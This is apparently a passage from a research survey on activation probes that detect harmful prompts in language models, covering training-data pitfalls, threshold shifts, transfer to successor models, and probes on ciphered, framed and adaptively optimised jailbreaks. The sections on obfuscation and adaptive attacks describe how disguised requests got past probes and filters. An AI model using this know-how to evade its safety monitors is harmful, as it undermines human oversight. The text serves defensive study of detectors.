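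An operator can set the threshold without harmful examples by fixing the false positive rate on benign traffic, but then does not know how many harmful requests get through.

Testing requires harmful and harmless examples that the builder has not used for anything else. The probe fitted to coin-toss labels would score 100% on its training examples but about 50% on new ones. The test should also separate properties that may have occurred together in the training data, so a test of the first probe in the worked case should include harmful commands and benign questions. Another safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only surface features. *How Language Models Choose Sides* did this, and its best probe scored 0.97, which was 17 points above what such features could explain, a much smaller margin than its lead over chance.

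When harmful examples are scarce, putting them to one of the three uses leaves fewer for the other two. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one to ten examples of the class they wanted to detect. For their main results, they set none aside for choosing the probes' settings, because someone with so few could not spare them. They could still measure how well the probes worked because they had plenty of labelled data for testing. A builder with only ten harmful examples in total would not have that data. Even if the builder used all ten for testing, a probe that misses one harmful request in five would have about an 11% chance of catching them all.

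Labels also depend on the judgement of annotators, who can disagree. Rao and colleagues asked three annotators whether each prompt in their test set was harmful. Agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, and a probe trained on labels chosen this way learns the majority's interpretation of the policy.

### What the argument leaves open

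The argument shows that examples determine what a probe detects, but not how many a builder needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that a few may sometimes be enough. When they trained probes to detect spam email using one to ten spam messages, including 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equally small number raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045. With 50 to 150 spam messages, the gain disappeared. They call spam a relatively simple concept for modern language models, and disguised harmful requests are probably harder. When they tested the probes on text messages, the extra legitimate emails did not clearly help. We would expect this if more examples of one kind cannot replace examples of a missing kind.

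The argument also doesn't require the examples to be real. The results in the worked case would be the same whether a child or a program wrote the mouse stories, as long as the activations were the same. In the spam experiment, a language model wrote extra examples from the few real ones. At the best setting, this helped about as much as doubling the number of real messages, but performance fell when synthetic messages outnumbered real ones by ten or twenty to one. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to detect the language model's writing style, which would be the same failure as detecting questions instead of harm.

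Finally, the worked case assumes that the host model represents the harm in a disguised request, even if only at 0.4. If the value were 0, both mouse stories would be at (0, 0, 1), and no probe could tell them apart, however many examples it had. Wang and colleagues found that three host models, when asked directly, correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in two harmful datasets. This is good evidence that these models can recognise such harm, but it does not show that a linear probe can find it in the activations at a particular layer, or that the models would do as well with disguised requests.

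*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* argues that a probe's accuracy is not a reliable sign that the activations contain a concept, since the probe may be using something correlated with it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise found that probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only accompany it.

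## Probe experiments: what the training examples taught

*False Sense of Security* presents the main experimental case against probes. Wang and colleagues trained probes on undisguised harmful requests and concluded that the probes had learned shallow patterns in the wording instead of harm, and that this weakness is inherent in probing. The second conclusion is doubtful, because later probes trained on other examples did much better on the same tests.

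### High scores on familiar data, low scores elsewhere

Wang's team tested seven chat models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For each prompt, they took the last token's activation at the last layer. Their probe was a support vector machine, which finds the max-margin boundary described in the previous section.

They first mixed one harmful and one benign collection of prompts and held out 20% for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every model and pair of collections. They then trained new probes on Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions, combined with either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which are both harmful collections. They tested these probes on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and ordinary ones from Dolly, three collections not used in training. The ranges below cover the seven models.

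| Harmful training set | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench requests. A threshold that was too high for the new data could explain a low catch rate, but would not by itself explain this difference. Flagging prompts at random would not favour either group. These probes seem to have learned to associate harm with something that was more common in the harmless prompts.

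Changing the layer did not help much. Probes on the first layer caught 23% to 33% of AdvBench, and probes on the middle and last layers caught 32% to 46%. The first-layer probes were still 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. The host model has done very little processing at that layer, so surface features must be almost enough to separate those collections.

Wang's team confirmed this with naive Bayes classifiers, which learn how typical each word or short phrase is of harmful prompts and never use the host model. Their accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. This shows that the test on familiar data is too easy, but not that the probes relied on the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. The comparison also covers only familiar data, so it does not show whether the naive Bayes classifiers would have done better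 or worse than the probes on HarmBench.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang's team asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The team trained probes on the original harmful requests and a collection of benign examples, then tested the probes on the rewrites.

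The probes had accuracies of 8% to 37% on the rewrites. The correct label for a rewrite is "benign", so the probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful. The table's caption contradicts these figures by stating that the probes "maintain high accuracy" on the rewritten prompts. The paper's later discussion correctly states that the probes misclassified harmless requests as harmful.

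GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% for AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang's team infer that the probes had been reacting to "instructional patterns", meaning the way harmful requests are usually phrased.

This is good evidence that phrasing mattered, but it has two problems. First, the team told GPT-4o to use harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A language model may well represent such a near-misspelling as the original phrase. If so, the probe would be reacting to a trace of the harmful meaning. Second, the team paraphrased only the harmless rewrites. If they had paraphrased the harmful originals too, we would know whether the probes still detected harmful content in new wording or classified anything unlike their training data as harmless.

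The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process. Certain words were therefore enough to trigger them, even in innocent requests.

### Were the probes separating questions from commands?

Wang's probes may have failed like the invented one in the previous section, which learned to detect questions instead of harm.

ForbiddenQuestions, judging by its name, consists of questions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives a command, "Give three tips for staying healthy", as a typical Alpaca prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) prints one sample each from AdvBench and Dolly. The AdvBench sample is a command beginning "Suggest methods for", and the Dolly sample is a question, "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" If these examples are typical, a probe trained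 on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca could tell the two datasets apart just by whether a prompt is a question or a command. It would then miss the harmful commands in AdvBench and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly, as the actual probes did.

This explanation is inferred from a name and a few samples. Wang's team do not break down their results by grammatical form, and a difference in topic or length could have had the same effect. It would be easy to test by rewriting the AdvBench commands as questions and checking whether the probes caught more of them.

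Grammatical form also can't explain every result. In the rewriting experiment, some probes were trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. If both datasets consist mostly of commands, these probes could not have told them apart by form, yet they still flagged most of the harmless rewrites. They must have learned something else about AdvBench's phrasing or vocabulary.

Wang's team describe learning superficial patterns as "inherent to the probing paradigm". The problem persisted when they varied the host model, the layer and the type of classifier. But their transfer test used only two harmful training sets, both paired with the same benign one, and they did not test whether better examples would have produced a better probe.

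### Other examples, other results

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) also tested probes that read a single activation at the end of the prompt. Its three host models included Llama-3.1-8B, which Wang had also used. Doda trained the probes on prompts from the data for SafeSwitch, an existing safety system built around a probe. They caught 96% to 100% of HarmBench and over 99% of AdvBench. Wang's two probes for Llama-3.1-8B had caught 7.5% and 29% of HarmBench.

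The two studies also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not prove that the training examples made the difference. For example, Doda's probes were small neural networks, although Wang's team had found that a small neural network did no better than a linear classifier on the harmless rewrites. The comparison does show that the performance of a probe trained on other data need not collapse on HarmBench. Doda's probes had less trouble with alarming words, but they still flagged 23% to 36% of the safe XSTest prompts.

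Even a large and varied training set may not be enough. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, then repeatedly trained a probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they did not. With HarmBench left out, the probe classified only 43% of its requests correctly. Reading a later token, just before the model's answer begins, raised this to 65%.

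The gap may arise partly because many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by identifying the source. A separate classifier identified the source from the activations 89% of the time. But the gap remained in datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not close it.

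Part of the problem may be that nothing prompts the host model to classify a request by the time it reaches the last token. Wang's team found that models recognised harm very well when asked directly. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) therefore added a short instruction to classify the message and read the activation after it. With HarmBench left out of training, this raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.81 to 0.91. An instruction to choose between classes called "A" and "B" improved the average ranking about as much as one that named "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that the probe then detects true harmfulness, but their result suggests that some earlier probes failed because of where they read the activations, not only because of their training examples.

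The best test of the training data itself comes from a neighbouring problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect such instructions in six host models. In the usual training data, the negative examples come from other points in the attacked conversations, so the probe can learn when attacks tend to occur. A classifier using seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without any activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

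Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the attack. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They kept the classifier and the layer the same and measured false alarms on new tasks in the same applications, with these median results:

| Examples added to the usual data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
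|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

Adding clean twins to the training data did little to stop the probe flagging look-alikes. Adding look-alikes reduced both errors, but the probe did best with both kinds of example, as we would expect from the worked case. The full set of additions also included attacks without the special formatting. The probe trained with this set still flagged 96% of such attacks in these applications, so it had not simply become less likely to flag inputs in general.

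### Following a harm score through the layers

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a detector that reads activations at every layer. At each layer, it uses linear discriminant analysis to find a direction that separates harmful from benign training prompts. This method takes the difference between the two groups' mean activations and corrects it for how much activations vary within each group. HERALD then measures how closely the last token's activation points in that direction. For a 32-layer model, this gives 32 scores, which tend to rise steadily for harmful prompts and stay flat or fluctuate for benign ones.

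HERALD summarises the scores in seven numbers, including the final score, the total rise, how consistently the scores rise, and the layer at which they first become high. A very small neural network turns these into a decision. An auditor could also use the numbers to see where in the host model the signal appeared, but not what the harm is.

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, the data behind the WildGuard guard model, and tested it on eight benchmarks, including WildGuardMix itself. With OLMo2-7B as the host model, HERALD's average F1 was 89.3, compared with 87.8 for the best of four guard models, which the paper labels only A to D. With the other three host models, HERALD averaged between 84.7 and 86.3, below the best guard model.

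HERALD's F1 also varied widely between datasets around its average of 89.3. It was 97.4 on HarmBench but 73.1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 74.6 on ToxicChat, where the best guard model scored 81.5 and 78.9. The last layer's score alone gave an average of 87.8, and following the scores through the earlier layers added 1.5 points.

In an experiment resembling Wang's transfer test, Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD only on Aegis, another safety dataset, and tested it on HarmBench. F1 fell from about 97 or 98 to between 85 and 89, depending on the host model. This is a clear loss but much smaller than the one Wang's team found, which counts against the claim that every probe fails on unfamiliar data. Even a linear classifier on the embedding layer, before the model's main processing, scored between 77 and 82 where results are reported. This suggests that a detector can do fairly well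 on HarmBench without using much of the host model's processing.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* used a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each dataset and tested it on prompts from the same dataset, as Wang's team did in the test where accuracy exceeded 98%. The probes reached F1 scores of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak score covers only the plain prompts, not the obfuscated ones. On AEGIS 2.0 the probe beat WildGuard, which scored 81.9, but the probe had the advantage of training on AEGIS 2.0's own examples. These results show that the activations contain enough information to sort prompts similar to the training examples, but they don't show how well a probe would sort prompts from other sources.

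### The same probe on a successor model

A probe may also have to work on an unfamiliar host model. Developers often release a base model and then train it further to produce successors, and an operator would rather not build a new probe for each successor.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on four base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, using the 450 prompts in XSTest. It then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of that base model and to a "distilled" version trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

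For each model, the study computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. AUROC on held-out types of XSTest prompt was between 0.88 and 0.93 for the base models and changed by no more than 0.027 in the successors.

A linear probe can keep most of its separation between safe and unsafe prompts after a rotation of 35 degrees, because it responds only to the part of an activation that lies along w. If the difference between the two groups originally lay exactly along w and then rotated by an angle θ, the part still along w is cos θ of the whole, which is 0.87 for 30 degrees. The probe then keeps 87% of the separation, provided the scores within each group are spread as before. On the distilled models, the probes kept more, between 88% and 98%. When the groups are already far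 apart, a loss of this size has little effect on how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a benign one.

Directions based on properties unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the distilled models, so the rotation was not specific to harm. An operator has to test the probe on the successor model, because the angle did not predict how well a probe would transfer.

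The probes did worse on new prompts. On OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful, the base-model probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84. A classifier that used only the text reached 0.64, just 0.03 below the weakest probe. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also 29% to 42% of the benign ones. Some of the flagged benign prompts may be mislabelled, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process rather than an independent judgement of harm.

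Training on XSTest's matched prompts should have kept the probes from relying on alarming words. This worked on XSTest itself but much less well on OR-Bench, whose benign prompts are written differently. Matched examples in one style apparently do not prevent the problem in every other style.

### Why thresholds fail when the ranking holds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but whether an input passes a threshold depends on the size of its score. The four harmful and five benign inputs in the first section gave an AUROC of 0.85. If the same probe screened similar messages from another application, a greeting that appears in all of them could lower w·h + b by 1.5 for every message.

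| | Harmful inputs | Benign inputs | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.92, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 | 3 harmful, 1 benign |
| After | 0.72, 0.47, 0.25, 0.09 | 0.34, 0.13, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 harmful, 0 benign |

The order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.85, but the probe now catches one harmful input instead of three. In general, if every activation moves by the same amount δ, every total moves by w·δ. A change in topic or formatting, or further training of the host model, could cause such a shift.

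A shift in the other direction produces more false alarms, which may be what happened with the distilled models. On OR-Bench, the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by at most 0.042 and rose for two of the four models, but the share of harmful-sounding benign prompts that the probes flagged increased from 29–42% to 38–68%.

Kale and Vishwanath found lower scores in applications outside the training data. On these applications, their improved probe ranked plainly worded attacks above clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. At the default threshold, it caught only 58% of these attacks, while the standard probe caught 95%. But the standard probe also flagged 70% of the clean twins, compared with 6% for the improved probe, so comparing catch rates alone would be misleading.

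The operator can correct the threshold using benign messages alone from the new application only if harmful and benign scores have shifted by the same amount. In the successor-model study, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The scores also ranked toxic prompts above benign ones less reliably on OR-Bench than on XSTest, so a lower threshold would catch more toxic prompts but also cause many false alarms.

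The choice of benign messages matters too. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that a probe flagged harmless requests written in the style of an attack when its threshold was set only on alarming benign prompts, but not when it was set on a mixture of benign prompts.

AUROC depends on which benign prompts the test includes. The base-model probes scored 0.94 to 1.00 at distinguishing OR-Bench's toxic prompts from Alpaca's everyday instructions, but only 0.67 to 0.84 at distinguishing them from OR-Bench's benign prompts that sound harmful.

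### What a fair test set contains

The previous section recommended checking whether a probe detects questions instead of harm. A fair test checks for other misleading clues too. In the household that keeps its birthday presents secret, the following four inputs would be useful:

| Test input | Correct decision | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me where my presents are" | Flag | The probe detects questions |
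| "Where are my pyjamas?" | Pass | The probe reacts to the form of a typical harmful request |
| "Which cupboard has the presents in it?" | Flag | The probe knows only the phrasing it was trained on |
| "How do I wrap presents?" | Pass | The probe reacts to the word "presents" |

Wang's harmless rewrites are of the second kind, and XSTest's safe prompts are of the fourth. The paraphrasing experiment lacked examples of the third. A real test would need many examples of each kind, because a single error could have several causes.

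The test should use collections that the detector was not trained on, because Wang's results show that holding back some prompts from the training collections is not enough. Each test collection should contain both harmful and benign prompts, so that recognising the source does not give away the answer. People should label the prompts according to the policy, not by whether a model refuses them, because models also refuse harmless requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* describes a student who asked for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused, and a detector that read its activations just before the answer also flagged the request.

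The test also needs a large sample of ordinary traffic, because operators usually want very few false alarms. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a probe that wrongly flags 1% of such prompts would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 randomly chosen benign messages with no false alarms.

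Besides comparing the probe with a text-only classifier, testers should fix the threshold before they see the results and report each dataset separately. When David and Fomin added an instruction that only told Llama-3.1-8B to read the message carefully, the probe's average AUROC barely changed, even though the probe improved on the HarmBench dataset and its AUROC on another dataset, Mosscap, fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

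## Experiments with obfuscated harmful inputs

Most harmful requests in the experiments so far stated their purpose openly. Obfuscated requests may use an encoding, indirect wording, or a fictional or professional framing, like the child's story about the mouse. Others spread the harmful content over a long text, so no single passage looks alarming.

The worked example assumed that the host model represents some of the harm in a disguised request. Experiments suggest that it often does once it can decode the request, but that a probe can still miss the harm completely.

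### The decoding hypothesis

The host model has to work out what a disguised request means in order to answer it. For example, it cannot describe the mouse's route past the wrapping paper without connecting that route to where the presents are. The request's meaning should therefore appear in the activations at some layer, even if the wording hides it. A probe could not detect a request that the model cannot decode, but such a request would do little damage because the model could not answer it.

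This argument shows that the model represents what the request asks for, but not that it represents the request as harmful. The model might treat the mouse's route as just another story detail. The argument also doesn't show that the model represents the harm in a disguised request along the direction a probe learned from other examples.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) partly supports the hypothesis. In its experiments, some jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) suppressed the model's internal refusal signal while its activations still represented the request as harmful. But with persuasion-based jailbreaks, the activations sometimes represented a harmful request as harmless.

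*HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers. Where the two directions are nearly perpendicular, disguising a request can weaken one signal and leave the other intact, so a probe that has learned to predict refusal instead of harm may miss requests that a probe for harm would catch. *HARC* also proposes that the model may still recognise the harm while it writes its answer. If so, the answer's activations would be worth reading as well as the request's.

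### Ciphers that the host model has learned

The clearest evidence for the decoding hypothesis comes from He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful conversations about biology, then encoded the users' messages with five ciphers that replace or rearrange characters. The model could not decode the messages, and the probes' AUROC on them was between 0.57 and 0.67.

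Next, they fine-tuned the model on each cipher, using encoded chat conversations and explanations of how the cipher worked, but left the probes unchanged. AUROC rose to between 96% and 99%, close to the 99.9% that their new probe reached on messages without a cipher. The abstract gives an AUROC of "over 98.85%", but the detailed results for the new probe range from 97.07% to 98.94%.

The probes had not been retrained, so the improvement must have come from the host model's new ability to read the ciphers, as the hypothesis predicts. A similar test with languages also supports the hypothesis. Probes trained only on English conversations had an AUROC of 0.997 on other languages, almost the same as probes trained on an equally large multilingual set.

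These results do not show that plain examples are enough, because the probes' training data contained other kinds of obfuscated attack. He and colleagues report only AUROC for the ciphers, so we do not know whether the original threshold would still have worked.

Variety in the training data may matter more than this experiment suggests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) trained one probe on activations from many fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B, some of which had learned ciphers. It then tested the probe on new ciphers, including one of an unfamiliar type. According to the paper, training on all the versions together was key to the probe's performance on new ciphers, whereas He's probes needed no examples from fine-tuned models. The two studies used different models and data, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

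Ciphers are also the easiest case for the hypothesis, because decoding one recovers a plain request. The request for a mouse story, however, is still a request for a story after the model has understood it.

### Requiring agreement across a stretch of text

The cipher experiments were a side test. He et al. mainly wanted to stop probes from reacting to isolated words, which is a particular problem in biology, where researchers and attackers use the same terms. They also wanted to detect harm that is spread over a long conversation.

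The experiments started with the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It computes a logit for each token and averages the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. The windows with the highest averages count most during training, so the probe can fit the labels by finding a few words that suggest harm.

He and colleagues instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows. For example, suppose a harmless message mentions hidden presents once and its three windows score 4, −1 and −1, while those of the mouse story score 3, 3 and 2. The harmless message looks more harmful if only the highest score counts (4 to 3), but the mouse story does if all three are averaged (2.67 to 0.67).

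The real method is less strict than this example because its windows overlap. A single extreme token falls within 16 consecutive windows, so it could fill all eight places by itself. A second change deals with such spikes more directly by adding a training penalty when the window scores in a benign conversation vary a lot. The team did not apply the penalty to harmful conversations, where the evidence may be scattered, and found that applying it there generally made detection worse.

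They measured the benefit with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lowest rates. On two biology test sets, with Llama-3.1-8B as the host model, this score rose from 65% for the earlier probe to 79% with the eight-window average, and to 82% when they added the penalty. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also reached 82%. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%.

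All four types of probe in the cipher test did about equally well, so agreement across windows does not explain that result. Agreement across windows also did not eliminate false positives on harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones. Most of the probes flagged a conversation about strategy in a video game where the player spreads a disease, and He and colleagues say that performance still gets worse in long expert discussions full of technical terms.

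### Separating the goal from the framing

Fictional and professional framings partly change the request itself, so harmful requests that use them may be harder to recognise than requests written in cipher. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt as a goal combined with a framing, and try to separate the two in the activations. In the mouse story, the goal is to find the presents and the framing is a bedtime story.

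The dataset of 6,269 prompts was built from known jailbreaks and benign prompts. GPT-4.1 rewrote each one, either keeping the framing and changing the goal or keeping the goal and changing the framing. The dataset also includes the goals without any framing. Together, the prompts form about 87,000 pairs that share a goal and 89,000 that share a framing.

A small network then learned to turn each activation into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training made the framing lists of two prompts more alike if the prompts shared a framing and less alike if they did not, and did the same for goals. It also discouraged overlap between the goal and framing lists, while requiring them to retain enough information to reconstruct the activation.

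The separation was only partial. In Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, but differences in goal also explained 18%.

The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It learns the expected range from about 1,200 benign prompts and flags anything beyond the 95th percentile, so it wrongly flags roughly 5% of similar benign prompts. The stronger version also chooses which layer to read by checking where harmful and benign prompts differ most. Farzam and colleagues call their training self-supervised, but it still depends on harmful examples, both in the pairs and in the choice of layer.

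On their own collection, this version was between 74% and 94% accurate across eight host models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, reached 59% to 75%. Reading only the last layer gave 58% to 82% and was less accurate than JBShield on Llama-2-7B.

A further comparison with the guard model Llama Guard is less convincing, because the two detectors were apparently tested on different mixtures of prompts. Llama Guard's accuracy of 0.60 and F1 of 0.75 are what we would expect on a test with only harmful prompts, but FrameShield's accuracy of 0.96 and F1 of 0.86 could not both occur on such a test.

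FrameShield uses the framing, so it can recognise a familiar disguise around a new goal. But the stories about the mouse's route and the mouse who bakes have the same framing. If framing were perfectly separated from goal, FrameShield would have to treat them alike. A detector also needs information about the goal to tell them apart.

### When the attack adapts

The attacks in the tests above did not adapt to the detector. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) also tested attacks that did adapt. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model that is fairly easy to manipulate, using 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. They presented each request in three forms: plain, with the same fixed ending as every other request, and in a version that an automated search had adapted to the safeguard. The table shows the share of requests blocked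 by each of four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Plain | Fixed ending | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe on an early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The filter is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It blocked every request with the fixed ending, which is improbable text, but none of the adapted requests, which read as normal prose.

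The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.933 at separating plain harmful requests from the benchmark's benign ones. It blocked none of 300 adapted prompts over three runs of the search, and even the highest-scoring prompt was well below the threshold.

The probe also wrongly flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which are written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set its threshold to flag only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

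Disguising harmful prompts seems to have been enough to get most of them past the probe, even when the search that produced them had not targeted it. In another test, the probe received 800 prompts from eight searches, only one of which had targeted it, and blocked 30. The other seven searches had tried to make Vicuna comply or to get past other safeguards.

This is also a problem for the simplest version of the decoding hypothesis. With the probe in place, Vicuna gave harmful answers in 73% of the adapted attempts, so it had understood many of the requests. The harmfulness of these requests may have been readable in another layer, along another direction or only while the model was answering. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not retrain the probe on the adapted prompts, so we cannot determine which from their results.

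On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, a probe built in the same way blocked 48 of 100 adapted prompts. For these 48 requests, the search had found no version that got past the probe, but the model would have given a harmful answer to only one of them even without any safeguard.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that internal harmfulness scores tend to rank successful jailbreaks below unsuccessful ones. This makes sense if a model refuses when it recognises harm, because successful attacks will often be those in which it recognised less harm. A probe's catch rate across all obfuscated prompts can therefore overstate the share of successful attacks it stops. The paper also cites earlier work in which probes trained to predict whether an attack succeeds, instead of whether the input is harmful, did worse than chance on unfamiliar kinds of attack, so changing the training target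 is not an easy solution.

The guard model was much stronger in this comparison, but its result also depended on the attack. With the guard in place, Vicuna gave harmful answers in 3% of attempts under the first search. When a language model rewrote the requests, the rate rose to 19%, with about a thirtieth as many tries.

Fomin found a different ranking on fixed data. A probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 3.7%, while one guard model caught 28.9% with a false positive rate of 3.0%. On plain harmful requests, the guard model caught 97.4% and the probe caught 64.7%.

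### Why the results differ

The near-perfect scores reported by He and the zero reported by Alotaibi and Ahmed are compatible, because the probes were tested on requests disguised in different ways. In the cipher test, the host model could recover the original request exactly. The adapted prompts surrounded the request with other text that changed how the model processed it.

The two experiments also differed in how closely the training examples resembled the test. The training data for He's probes contained no ciphers but included other obfuscated attacks on the same subject. Farzam's network was trained on framings produced by the same method as those in its main test. Neither result shows how well a detector would handle a kind of disguise unlike anything in its training data.

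A probe's results also depend on which part of the host model it reads. The probes from He's team combine all the layers and follow the whole conversation, including the model's answer, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes each read the prompt at a single layer. For detecting harmful biology, He's team got better results from the outputs of components within each layer than from the running total that most probes use. Farzam and colleagues found that goal and framing were clearest at different layers, so the best layer for detecting a disguise may not be the best one for detecting harm.

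Results from early layers need particular caution. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreaks and benign prompts were already separable in early layers, and suggests that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it receives the text. But as with Wang's first-layer probes, the easy separation may come from surface differences between the jailbreak and benign collections. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe mostly detected topic. It separated two harmless collections from each other (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful requests from benign ones (0.643).

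### What a fixed collection of obfuscated examples can buy

In the cipher test, teaching the host model to read the text made the harm detectable from its activations. Obfuscated training examples are instead meant to help the probe use what the model represents. None of these studies compared the same probe trained with and without obfuscated harmful examples, so they do not show how much such examples help.

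Some evidence suggests that training examples can prepare a probe for disguises they do not include. For a second subject, chemical weapons, He's team generated all the training requests with a language model. They combined rules from a written policy with different personas and persuasive framings, and produced a harmful and a harmless request for each combination so that the probe would not learn to treat the framing itself as harmful. When they tested the probe on attacks from an earlier red-teaming exercise, it reached an AUROC of 0.987 for Llama-3.1-8B. This result is encouraging, although the benign test prompts came from other sources, including exam questions, so differences in format may have made the task easier.

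A collection of known attacks is also useful against attacks that people copy. A detector trained on a particular attack should catch exact copies of it, and may also catch close variants, such as the same story with a different character. It is less likely to catch an attack that disguises the harmful request in a different way.

A large collection of prompts can still cover few such variations. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests detectors on twelve families of published jailbreaks, found that all the prompts in one family shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in their endings, so a probe could have learned to recognise that one request. The study therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the added endings. Developers can use the same comparison to check whether a probe detects the harmful request or the text added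 to disguise it.

*Beyond AUROC* reused the published attack texts without adapting them to the detectors it tested. This makes comparisons between detectors fair and repeatable, but it measures protection only against existing attacks. Attackers can optimise inputs against a probe, so its catch rate on a fixed collection is not a safe estimate of its catch rate against someone trying to defeat it.

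A better test would leave at least one whole form of disguise out of the training data, then have people or programs attack the finished detector, as Anthropic did in about 3,000 hours of red-teaming for an earlier system. The builder can add the successful attacks to the training set, along with harmless requests disguised in the same way. But the builder has to repeat the test after retraining the probe, because testing on the old attacks wouldn't measure how well it resists new ones.

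## Experiments with few or no harmful examples

A builder who retrains a detector on each successful attack can only respond to attacks that have already worked. A detector that needed few or no harmful examples would not have this problem, and its builders would not have to collect as much dangerous material. Researchers have tried flagging unusual inputs, splitting activations into features without using labels, asking the host model a question before reading its activations, and training on synthetic examples. Each approach reduces the number of labels needed, but none has yet removed the need for harmful examples.

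### Flagging whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection needs only benign training examples. The builder measures what normal inputs look like, and the detector flags inputs that differ too much from these, so the builder doesn't have to predict future attacks.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. It shows how far an activation lies from the benign average, relative to how much benign activations usually vary. If the numbers in an activation vary independently, the distance is

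D = √(Σ((hᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ)²)

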